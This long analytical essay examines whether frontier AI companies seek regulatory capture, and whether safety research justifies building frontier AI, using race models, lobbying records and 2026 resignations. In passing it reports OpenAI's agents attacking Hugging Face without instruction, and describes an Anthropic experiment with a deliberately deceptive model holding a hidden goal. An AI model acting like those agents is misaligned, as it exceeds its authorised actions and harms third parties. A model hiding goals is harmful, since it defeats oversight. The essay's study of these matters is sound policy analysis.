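If the small firm closes, all its customers move to the large firm, and half of the extra revenue is profit, the large firm gains $25 million, or $5 million after paying $20 million for compliance. But if five large firms share those customers equally, each gains $5 million and pays $20 million, a net loss of $15 million. If the rule drives out 20 such small firms, each large firm gains $100 million, or $80 million after compliance.

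Salop and Scheffman suggest checking whether a strategy benefits the dominant firm, injures its rivals and harms consumers. This test is useful, but their measure of welfare counts only customers and companies. A rule that prevents an epidemic also helps people who don't use AI, so it could harm competition and still be worth having.

### The accusation since 2023

In May 2023 Sam Altman asked a Senate subcommittee to create an agency that would license AI development "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke licences. He also wanted independent audits and safety tests that a model must pass before deployment. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, another witness, the AI researcher Gary Marcus, supported licensing but warned that only big companies might be able to meet the requirements. Senator Josh Hawley thought the industry would probably end up controlling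 a new agency, as it had others, and suggested letting people sue AI companies instead.

Altman said the regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders, not on start-ups or open-source projects. But when Senator Cory Booker asked about concentration, Altman said that having few companies at the frontier was dangerous in some ways but would also give governments fewer to watch. That is a reasonable safety argument, but it also serves the interests of established companies.

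Two months later Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI start-ups, compared large AI companies to the bootleggers. *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the ‘big companies’ that want to regulate A.I.* (Confino, 2023) reports that he accused them of wanting a "government-protected cartel" that only firms with fleets of lawyers could join. He also accused them of lobbying for protection against open-source software as well as start-ups, which he considered even worse. His firm declined to say which companies he meant. Andreessen had a commercial interest in opposing such rules, both through his firm's investments in start-ups and as a board member of Meta, which publishes model weights.

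Critics repeated the accusation when Amodei proposed a legal speed limit in November 2026. Freedom Bunker (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, who argued that rules aimed at developers with large legal teams let those developers write the rules and shut out later entrants. According to Alberto, China's Global Times had already described Amodei's September proposal as an attempt to create "regulatory monopolies".

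### Exemptions and clear rules

Legislators can avoid much of the problem by exempting small firms. Most of SB 53's duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million, so the small firm in the example would avoid nearly all the cost. A company that grew past $500 million would have to pay the $20 million, but that would be about 4% of its revenue, too little to be much of a barrier.

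But thresholds can be badly designed. SB 1047, a stricter California bill from 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) objected that several start-ups it had funded had raised well over $100 million for training, and that some modified copies of a covered model would also be covered, no matter how little the changes cost. The first objection is weak, because a company that raises $100 million may not spend it all on one model, and a company with that much money can afford legal advice. The second is stronger, because many small firms build products by modifying someone else's model.

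The firm also pointed out that the computing power used in training was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a developer now using a tenth of the limit would reach it in less than two years. Legislators can raise a limit as the technology changes, but they may be slow to do so.

Clear rules can also help new companies. Customers can rarely judge a model's safety, so they may choose a famous developer. If an independent tester approves both the famous model and an unknown one, the newcomer can compete on price. Investors can also learn from a published standard what a new developer must spend before it can launch. They could not learn this from the informal process that the White House used in June 2026, which also favoured companies with good contacts in Washington. But testing helps newcomers only if they can afford it and don't have to wait months for it.

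Investors also have a fair point about the cost of state laws. If 50 states each imposed different duties costing $2 million a year, a developer would pay $100 million a year, which a large company could afford far more easily than a small one. This is a good reason to have one national rule, but it doesn't justify making that rule lenient.

### What the companies asked for

OpenAI (2024) opposed SB 1047, arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier models because it has the expertise on biological weapons and national security. The bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). His reply is a little unfair, since a company can reasonably object to who enforces a rule. But the federal bills OpenAI said it supported would have backed the government's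 AI safety institute, research access and education, and none would have imposed duties on OpenAI like those in SB 1047.

Google and Meta also opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, and after legislators made some of them, including dropping plans for a new state regulator, it judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its harms. Fortune (2024) reported that Anthropic still worried about overly broad enforcement. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

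Andreessen Horowitz told Wiener that nearly every major developer and investor had concerns about SB 1047, and that its certification rules would benefit big tech. Both could be true if the large companies misjudged their interests or expected the bill's direct costs to exceed any gain from weaker competition. But the companies' opposition is fairly good evidence that they weren't trying to use this bill to shut out start-ups.

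By May 2025 Altman had changed his position too. Testifying in the Senate again, he urged legislators to keep doing what had worked and avoid a "silly mistake", and Fortune (2025) described this testimony as "worlds away" from his 2023 call for licensing. Neither explanation of what he said in 2023 fits this change well. By 2025 OpenAI had more competitors and more capable models, so it should have wanted licences more, whether its aim was to shut out competitors or to improve safety. A simpler explanation is that OpenAI found the political climate friendlier and saw a chance to avoid expensive rules.

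Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in 2025, but OpenAI, Google and Meta did not. OpenAI had signed both the EU's code of practice and a testing agreement with a federal agency, and it asked the state to treat any developer that had signed either one as compliant. SB 53 also suited Anthropic, which already published a safety framework and test results. Amodei argued for starting with disclosure because the exact risks were still unclear. That is a good argument, but it also led Anthropic to support a law that required it to change very little.

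### Money in the 2026 midterms

The companies and their investors also paid for election campaigns, mostly through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts in American elections. Leading the Future, the largest group on the industry side, backs candidates who want one national approach to AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC* (2026). Public First supports stricter oversight and more freedom for states.

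| Company or investor | SB 1047 | State laws | Money for the 2026 elections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Qualified support after changes | Wants a federal minimum that states can exceed | About $40 million to Public First |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Wants federal regulation only | $25 million to Leading the Future from its president and his wife |
| Google | Opposed | Wants federal rules to override state ones | Part of a $17 million California campaign |
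| Meta | Opposed | Campaigns against strict state rules | $65 million, of which it took back $25 million |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed | Wants a single national approach | About $100 million to Leading the Future |

Anthropic contributed half of the $80 million that Public First had raised by September, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). The figures for Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, come from the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026). OpenAI says it is independent of Leading the Future, though its global policy chief reportedly helped conceive the group.

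Meta's main group aims partly to counter state regulation of AI, according to *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025). The Daily Beast's *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (2026) reports that Meta called the refunds "adjustments" and did not explain them. Google's spending is harder to interpret because Google and Meta provided most of the money for California Leads, which backed moderate Democrats but says it does not advocate for any particular issue, according to the Los Angeles Times' *After Silicon Valley spending spree* (2026).

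The two national groups spent similar amounts. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) puts Public First's spending at more than $63 million and Leading the Future's at at least $54 million. UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* gives lower totals from federal filings up to 20 October, about $39 million for groups seeking stronger safeguards and $34 million for Leading the Future's network. Those totals leave out the last two weeks before the election and include only some kinds of spending. By either measure, supporters of stricter rules were not heavily outspent in federal races. The industry had much more money in state races because of Meta.

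Their most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act and ran for Congress. Leading the Future's network spent $8.3 million against him, and an Anthropic-backed group spent about $15 million for him. He lost the primary 39% to 35%. After the race, OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a second planned donation of $25 million.

In November, 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, as did 10 of Public First's 17. Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats, so its higher win rate does not show that it chose better or persuaded more voters. Its support also does not guarantee that a candidate will back its funders' policies. It spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then came out in favour of state AI rules that its funders oppose.

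### Stricter, looser or already met?

OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz mostly sought looser rules, or federal rules that would replace stricter state ones. On SB 53, OpenAI asked for a rule it already met. Until 2026, Anthropic supported rules it already met or could meet cheaply. It has since asked for some that would cost it much more, including a government power to block its models.

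Companies can capture regulation by weakening it, which benefits every developer, and this record fits that kind of capture better than the kind Andreessen described. A strict licensing system might keep out some competitors, but it would also give a regulator power over the companies that asked for it. A company spending billions of dollars to release models quickly may well gain more from avoiding a few weeks' delay than from keeping out a start-up with $50 million in sales.

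Developers that already spend heavily on safety are the most likely to gain from strict rules, because a law that made rivals spend as much would remove their cost disadvantage. Anthropic would benefit commercially from such a law, but this benefit would not depend on any company leaving the market, and the public would get more safety work from the other companies.

### Published weights

Models with published weights are the hardest case, because their developers can't recall them. Suppose a law requires developers to monitor for misuse, cut off dangerous users and shut a model down in an emergency. A company that sells access through its own servers can pay to comply, but a company that publishes weights can't comply at all, so the law would in effect ban its product.

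Andreessen Horowitz complained that SB 1047 favoured closed models and that its "kill switch" was too great a burden. The bill's final text required developers to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled. This removed a requirement that open developers could not meet, but it also meant that nobody had to be able to stop the other copies. Open developers have no continuing control over the models they release, so it is unfair to require it of them, but this lack of control is also the reason to worry about a dangerous open model.

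The commercial stakes are much larger than a $20 million compliance bill. Freedom Bunker reports that Chinese open-weight models can be up to 30 times cheaper to run, and that many American companies depend on them. If a safety rule removed that competition, developers that sell closed models would gain a lot and customers would lose a lot. On the other side, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz have had a financial interest in keeping open models legal.

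A fairer rule would require testing what a model can do before release, including after someone has tried to remove its safeguards. Open developers can prepare for this by removing dangerous material from the training data, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. A weak model would pass, and its developer could publish it. If a very dangerous model failed, an open developer could not publish it, but a closed developer might still be allowed to sell it behind filters. This would give closed developers a commercial advantage, but one that reflects a real difference in risk. Requiring developers to keep control of every model after release, however weak, would exclude open developers for much less benefit.

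Even a well-designed American rule would have limited reach. It could stop an American company from publishing a dangerous model, but it could not recall Chinese weights that people have already downloaded. If Americans could still legally use those weights, the rule might mostly move customers from American open models to Chinese ones.

### Telling capture from sincere support

In Yandle's Sunday law example, one could tell the groups apart by proposing an amendment that pays for police to arrest bootleggers. Baptists should welcome it and bootleggers should oppose it. The equivalent test for AI is to propose a change that keeps a rule's safety benefit but removes the commercial advantage it creates.

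For instance, a government could test small developers' models for free, or charge developers for testing in proportion to their revenue. If the large firm in the example paid $20 million, the small one would pay about $33,000 at the same rate. Companies that want fewer competitors would probably object to this more than companies that want safer models.

Large developers' support for exempting small firms is weaker evidence of sincerity, because small firms aren't their main rivals. OpenAI loses far more customers to Anthropic and Google than to a company with $50 million in sales. A developer's support for a rule that burdened it more than it burdened its closest competitors would be stronger evidence.

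Anthropic's record on this is mixed. It already admits outside evaluators and waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research, so laws requiring both practices would mainly burden other companies. But the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei suggests is much longer than Anthropic's own, and would hurt whichever company was ahead. In November, five months after officials forced Fable 5 off the market, Amodei repeated his call for the government to have the power to block models. A company interested only in profit would probably have become less keen on the idea after such an intervention.

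Alberto argues that Amodei called for regulation long before he had the power to impose it or influence governments, and takes this as a sign of honesty. Amodei's early calls are some evidence of an early belief, as Altman's 2015 warning was, but a sincere person can still propose a rule that benefits their company. A company's private lobbying would be more revealing. If its lobbyists publicly supported independent testing but privately asked that only firms with long experience of frontier models be allowed to do it, new testers and small developers would have good reason to suspect regulatory capture.

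The effects of a rule are easier to measure than the motives of its supporters. If SB 53 protects large companies, some developers should deliberately keep their revenue just below $500 million, fewer new developers should grow past that threshold, and customers should pay more for models of the same quality than they would without the law. SB 53 has been in force for only eleven months, and AI prices and capabilities have changed so quickly in that time that its effect would be very hard to detect.

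## Does safety work justify building frontier AI?

Anthropic says it builds frontier AI partly to make AI safer for everyone. Safety researchers do learn a lot from the best models, and rivals have copied some of Anthropic's practices, mostly the less demanding ones. It is much less clear that these gains outweigh the danger of adding another fast competitor, and the results of formal models of the AI race depend on who else is competing.

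The argument has five premises:

1. Somebody will build powerful AI whether or not careful people take part.
2. Research on making it safe requires access to the best models.
3. That access requires a lot of money.
4. Earning the money requires deployment.
5. A careful company at the frontier makes the others more careful.

Anthropic has made this kind of argument for years. In 2023, Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* reported that the company thought it could not lead on safety through theory and papers alone and had to build advanced models. But even if all five premises are true, building those models is justified only if the company reduces the risk from AI by more than it adds by speeding up the race.

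### Will somebody else build it?

TIME points out that a race began even though Anthropic held back its first Claude in 2022. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-level ability. Several of the people behind these projects dismissed safety concerns. The paper argues that careless development is faster and easier, so the least cautious developer may reach AGI first.

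But most of those projects had little chance of success. Alberto thinks that two American companies now dominate the frontier and that the others will struggle to catch up. ChinaTalk says Chinese developers would be about twice as far behind if they had no American models and methods to learn from. If that is right, powerful AI is coming soon partly because the companies that call it inevitable are building it. Even if somebody would eventually build it anyway, a company can still bring it forward by a year that safety researchers could have used.

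People who think a country must race to AGI often describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this, arguing that racing endangers the racer too, that the prize may be smaller than it looks, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If so, restraint by one side could make the other more willing to slow down. The American and Chinese governments both rejected Amodei's call in September, which was discouraging. But he was asking them to coordinate, and Anthropic had not slowed down first, so this was not much of a test of whether one side's restraint encourages the other's.

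### Do safety researchers need the best models?

Amodei says that studying early models to learn about the alignment of later ones is like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Some experiments also require control over a model's training, which a customer who can only send it questions does not have. In 2023 a Vox reporter watched Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, describe a version of Claude with a secret goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. Hubinger wanted to find out whether ordinary training on human feedback would remove the deception.

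But the comparison with bacteria raises a problem for Anthropic's earlier case. If the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about aligning later ones, building them did less for safety than the company suggested at the time. The premise is much more convincing now that models can act on their own for long periods and attack other computers.

Researchers don't have to work for a developer to study its models. Ren and colleagues tested models' honesty from outside, and METR's staff have worked inside Anthropic. Somebody has to build the models, but governments could require developers to give outside researchers access. At present, outsiders need the companies' permission, and Anthropic removed the most important evidence from METR's published report.

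### Money and customers

Training a frontier model is very expensive. Canada and Germany have awarded C$300 million to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to design safer AI, according to The Straits Times' *‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology*. The grant is large for safety research, but it would have covered only about two days of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

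Safety work used only about 6% of Anthropic's research compute in the week the company measured. Anthropic can reply that the other 94% helps produce the models that its safety researchers study. But then each dollar of safety research comes with many dollars of capability research, so the argument that safety work justifies building frontier AI depends heavily on Anthropic's influence over other companies.

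AI companies usually pay for this work by deploying their models, but they don't have to sell everything to everyone. Dubach notes that investors put $124 million into Anthropic in 2021, almost two years before it released a product. Anthropic later limited Mythos Preview to selected partners, and it refuses to sell to companies under Chinese control, even when they operate through other countries.

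Deployment can also teach a developer about real misuse. Amodei says Anthropic has seen and blocked possible attempts to use its models for biological weapons. A company that did not release its models would not learn about such attempts, but it also would not give people attempting misuse access to a model.

### The race to the top

Amodei argues that a successful company can spread good practice through hiring. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, Amodei asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down. Once a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

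This is plausible, because frontier developers compete fiercely for a small number of researchers. But the account is Amodei's own, and he gives no examples that outsiders could check. Zvi likes the idea but worries that candidates may mention a safety practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would mislead other companies about what recruits care about.

The public record offers some support. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks after Anthropic did, and Altman promised to admit outside evaluators soon after Amodei made the same promise. Altman's promise is better evidence because it was specific and came quickly, although the Hugging Face attack had already given OpenAI a good reason to make it. Dubach argues that similar safety frameworks don't prove Anthropic influenced the other companies, since all three faced similar pressure from regulators.

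Rivals have been much less willing to copy practices that annoy customers. OpenAI offered zero data retention when Anthropic ended it, and Amodei says competitors advertise their looser biology filters. Weaker practices have also spread, such as softer promises to pause. The pattern so far suggests that a careful company can improve its rivals' practices when the change is easy for them, but has much less influence when they would lose sales.

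Amodei acknowledges that a leading company puts more pressure on others to improve safety but also accelerates the field. He adds that this "race to the top" still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. Zvi takes this as a reason for Anthropic not to push so hard for the lead. Dubach proposes comparing how quickly rivals adopt a leader's safety practices with how quickly they match its capabilities. As of May, he thought capabilities were spreading faster.

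### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the level of safety that teams would choose if the first to build a very powerful AI won everything. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives the model's equations. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's *s* is the probability of avoiding a disaster that would leave everyone with nothing.

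If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds a rival winning. At *e* = 0 a team is as happy for a rival to win as to win itself, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the leader's capability is 0.2 higher than the runner-up's, both teams know this, and *e* is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the runner-up can win by going just below 0.4. This gives it an expected payoff of almost 0.4, compared with 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 for losing, so it cuts its safety and wins. The leader can prevent this only by choosing a level low enough that overtaking doesn't pay:

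*s* − 0.2 ≤ 0.5 × *s*, so *s* ≤ 0.4

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%, although both teams would be better off if both were fully safe. In general, the winner's safety level is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *μ*. A higher *μ* means that skill matters more relative to cutting corners. Their formula gives these results:

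| Assumptions | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1, *μ* = 1 | 67% | 83% |
| *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 1 | 42% | 67% |
| *e* = 1, *μ* = 4 | 23% | 45% |

On these assumptions, a new company makes the race more dangerous just by joining, because the leader is usually closer to the runner-up when there are more teams.

But every team in the model cares only about its own payoff, and Anthropic claims to be different. Suppose the leader in the earlier example insists on a safety level of 0.9 whatever its rivals do. If it has only one rival, that rival doesn't need to give up as much safety to win. It wins with a safety level just under 0.7, so the chance of disaster falls from 60% to about 30%.

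A second rival might have a capability 0.05 below the first one's. If the careful company still insists on a safety level of 0.9, the two rivals race each other, and the winner's safety falls to 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1. The chance of disaster is then 90%, compared with 60% if the careful company competes as hard as the others.

Anthropic's reason for dropping its unconditional promise to pause therefore makes sense in a race among many companies but not in a race between two. The actual race is somewhere in between, with Anthropic and OpenAI in front and Google and the Chinese developers not far behind.

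Bova and colleagues suggest reducing the danger by having every company promise to donate part of any enormous profits. Suppose all the teams pledge half the prize to causes they like fairly well, so that they consider a donation only 20% as bad as a disaster. Losing then hurts less, so *e* effectively falls from 0.5 to about 0.28, and the chance of disaster in the first example falls from 60% to 28%. Anthropic's founders have made a similar pledge to give away 80% of their wealth, but it doesn't bind their competitors.

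Experiments with people support part of the model. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants in a simplified race developed AI less safely when they fell behind. Similarly, real developers tend to delay releases mainly when they have a lead.

Later models differ on whether a large enough danger would stop the race. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), rivals race however large the catastrophe would be. If a company expects its rival to go ahead, and a disaster would hurt the company equally whoever caused it, the size of the disaster may not affect its choice. But according to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh (2026) found that a high risk rules out perpetual racing between two firms.

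The models also differ on openness. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing more about one another's capabilities can make teams less careful, while Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden capabilities make it harder for companies to keep to a slower pace. Outside evaluators could therefore help companies agree to slow down, but they could also make companies less careful by showing them how close their rivals are.

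### Taking back the gain

Cheaper safety doesn't always reduce danger, because a company may use the improvement to develop AI faster. Economists call this risk compensation. For example, a cyclist may ride less carefully when wearing a helmet. Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022) explore how this could happen in AI in *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*.

A simplified example with one company shows how a safety improvement could disappear completely. Suppose each point of performance earns the company the same amount, but also adds two percentage points to the chance of a disaster that would leave it with nothing. Its expected gain from performance *p* is

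*p* × (1 − 0.02 × *p*)

The company does best at 25 points, where the chance of disaster is 50%. Safety researchers then find a way to halve the danger of each point. The company now does best at 50 points, where the chance of disaster is still 50%.

The improvement does help if the company cannot go much faster. If nobody knows how to build a system better than 30 points, the company stops there and the risk falls to 30%. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* concludes from this that safety research may help most with companies that care little about safety, because they are already going as fast as they can. A fairly careful company can still speed up, and a small safety improvement may only encourage it to do so.

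Fable 5 partly fits this pattern. Better safeguards let Anthropic sell the public a model it would otherwise have restricted, so the company used part of its safety gain to deploy a more powerful model more widely.

In Trager and colleagues' model, a safety improvement can raise total risk, but only under restrictive assumptions that Modeling Cooperation considers unlikely to hold in practice. The model leaves out the more realistic danger that safety research may also help companies build more capable systems, as critics say research on human feedback did.

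*Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom*, a forum post, describes another way safety research could backfire. Reckless companies may reject even convincing safety research because it costs money, while careful ones may turn down profitable contracts and so have less to invest. The careful companies could then fall behind.

These arguments suggest when spending on safety is likely to reduce the total risk:

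| | Risk probably falls | Risk may stay the same or rise |
|---|---|---|
| Room to go faster | Developers are already near their limit | A little more risk buys a lot of performance |
| Who uses the new method | Careless developers too | Only careful developers, who then fall behind |
| Effect on capability | Small | Large |
| Who sets the acceptable risk | A regulator with a fixed limit | Each company, by watching its rivals |

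In the last row of the simplified example, a regulator limits risk to 10%. The company would have to stop at 5 points before the breakthrough and could go to 10 afterwards. Safety research would make the company more productive without making anyone less safe. So the case for safety research inside competing companies is much stronger when a law also limits the risk they can take.

### What "once it is safe" assumes

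A company that promises to deploy a model once it is safe treats deployment as the goal and safety as the last obstacle. It also assumes that researchers can establish safety before commercial pressure makes it stop waiting. This approach works reasonably well for a specific danger, such as help with a known biological weapon, because the company can add a filter and test it.

The argument that safety work justifies building frontier AI is much weaker for superintelligence. Hubinger, who now leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Hubinger thought the risk from present models was low, so this isn't a reason to withdraw current products. But a company without such a plan cannot know that it will finish the safety work before it builds a superintelligent system.

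The main alternative is a ban with conditions for lifting it. The October 2025 statement organised by the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be safe and strong public support for building it. Under a ban, nobody goes ahead while the evidence is unclear, whereas the first approach leaves that decision to the company.

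The condition about public support raises the question of who should decide what is right for the people affected, which safety tests cannot answer. In 2024 Amodei told TIME that Anthropic could "do the right thing" when its actions affected people who had not agreed to them, but this still leaves the company to decide what is right for those people. Coxon objected to this when resigning from Anthropic in September, writing that such a gamble "should not be launched from a private company's Slack".

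A ban also has costs. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could eventually prevent a third of those deaths, each year of delay would cost about 20 million lives. With about eight billion people alive, reducing the chance of extinction by a quarter of a percentage point would save the same number on average:

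20 million / 8 billion = 0.25%

Anyone who thinks a year's delay would reduce the risk by more than this should favour the delay, even without counting future generations. Hubinger puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, so on that estimate a year of safety work would need to remove only about a fortieth of the risk to justify the delay. Someone who puts the total risk at 0.1% should oppose it. The calculation is crude, but it suggests that large benefits are a good argument against delay only for people who think the risk is very small or that extra time would hardly reduce it.

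Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Zvi replies that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks Anthropic can do it safely, or how it would notice if it couldn't. Zvi also wants Amodei to say whether a pause would be desirable if every relevant country and company took part. The worry about authoritarian states would not apply to such a pause, so the answer would depend only on the other objections.

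### The critics of autumn 2026

Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining, not safety, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after four months there. He had previously worked at OpenAI, and in his announcement, reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Coxon wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. He thought American companies could agree to slow down, and that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

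Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Jacob Coxon considered the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure they were under, but did not call it fake. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up* reports that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but feared that it would do so as the race intensified. He gave up his shares by leaving about two months before he would have received any of them.

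Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger but stayed at Anthropic, which he believed was trying its best. Someone may reasonably stay at a company they wish were not racing if they expect their own work to help. But the belief that one's own company is the only responsible one becomes less convincing when people at several companies hold it.

Shortly before Coxon resigned, Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team to join METR. Benton (2026) argues in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition pushes every frontier developer to spend too little on safety. He thinks it is partly luck that Anthropic has not had an incident as severe as OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. At METR, an outside evaluator, he could continue to study frontier models without helping a company sell them.

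In October, Yoshua Bengio asked people who put safety first to leave the frontier AI companies. He shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the neural networks behind modern AI. Bengio (2026) concedes that employees have real reasons to stay, since they have far more information and resources than outsiders. But he thinks safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with the aim of making the next model easier to ship. He invites researchers to join LawZero and similar groups, so he has an interest in people following his advice, though he has much less to gain from a non-profit than he would from a frontier company.

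One objection is that if the most careful people leave, less careful people will make the decisions. This could be a serious loss at a company where safety staff can delay a launch, as they did at OpenAI with GPT-6.1 Astra. It matters less where managers ignore safety staff. Bengio's advice could also strengthen or weaken Amodei's race to the top. If companies fear losing researchers over safety, they may improve their practices to keep them. But if careful people refuse to work for any frontier company, the companies have less reason to compete for them.

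On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the non-profit Center for AI Safety published the "MisAnthropic Statement". At least 80 researchers, executives and academics had signed it, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). The signatories accused Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning about it, undercutting its own safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suited it. They concluded that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

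The signatories didn't all want the same thing. They included Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) also lists Guillaume Verdon, a leading advocate of faster AI development, and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI. Someone who wants AI to advance faster may object to Anthropic's lobbying for regulation but not to how fast it develops AI.

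The charge about self-improvement is well supported. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that Anthropic described a "virtuous cycle" to investors, in which each version of Claude helps build the next. The charge about pledges is also fair, because Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause. But the statement singles out a company that the Future of Life Institute's own index graded above its competitors in July. Anthropic can be the most careful frontier developer and still not be safe, since its grade was only a C+.

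The Center for AI Safety also argues that safety organisations hesitate to criticise Anthropic. It says in *AISN #86* that Anthropic's leaders are "roughly [the] sole funder" of the field. That is wrong on present figures, since Coefficient Giving supplied about 72% of the 2025 funding in Manifund's list. The claim could become more accurate if Anthropic's founders donate as much as they have promised.

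Anthropic did not immediately respond to the statement, but Amodei had recently answered similar criticism from Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. Calvin's criticisms included $500 billion in computing deals, the weaker policy on pausing, and an Anthropic comment that "you can't do safety from second place". In his reply, which thezvi reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei first listed choices that had cost the company money, including strict biology filters, the delay of Mythos and its refusal to sell to Chinese-controlled companies. He then called the computing deals ordinary business, defended the policy change as necessary flexibility, and accepted that Anthropic could have handled the comment better.

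The sacrifices Amodei listed are good evidence that Anthropic sometimes puts safety ahead of sales. They don't show that Anthropic's existence makes the world safer, because they leave out its effect on the speed of the AI race. thezvi thinks opinions of the company depend largely on how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. Anthropic's approach looks sensible if careful engineering and good management can do it, but if the problem is much harder, being more careful than OpenAI may not be enough.

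### If the danger is overstated

Some experts think the debate exaggerates the danger. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that AI researchers mostly reacted to "prophecies of doom" by face-palming, according to Mobile World Live's *Tech leaders warn of AI extinction threat*. LeCun shared the Turing Award with Bengio, so the disagreement is partly among experts. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Chief Scientist Warns 'Destruction of Humanity' as OpenAI Researcher Resigns* reports that LeCun has also questioned whether current language models can develop into the autonomous systems that worry Anthropic. Other critics argue that talk of extinction distracts from copyright disputes, environmental costs and unreliable products.

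The events of 2026 have weakened the claim that language models can't act on their own. OpenAI's agents attacked a company without being instructed to, and METR's researchers believe that AI is a large part of why Anthropic's models are improving faster. But a system can be autonomous without being able to destroy humanity, and nobody has a reliable way to estimate the chance of extinction.

If sceptics are right that frontier AI is not unusually dangerous, developers can defend building it as they would any other useful product, by showing that its benefits exceed its harms. But they lose their main reason for saying that a careful company has to be at the frontier. The argument for building AI in order to make it safe works only if the danger is serious enough to need a careful leader but still within that leader's control.
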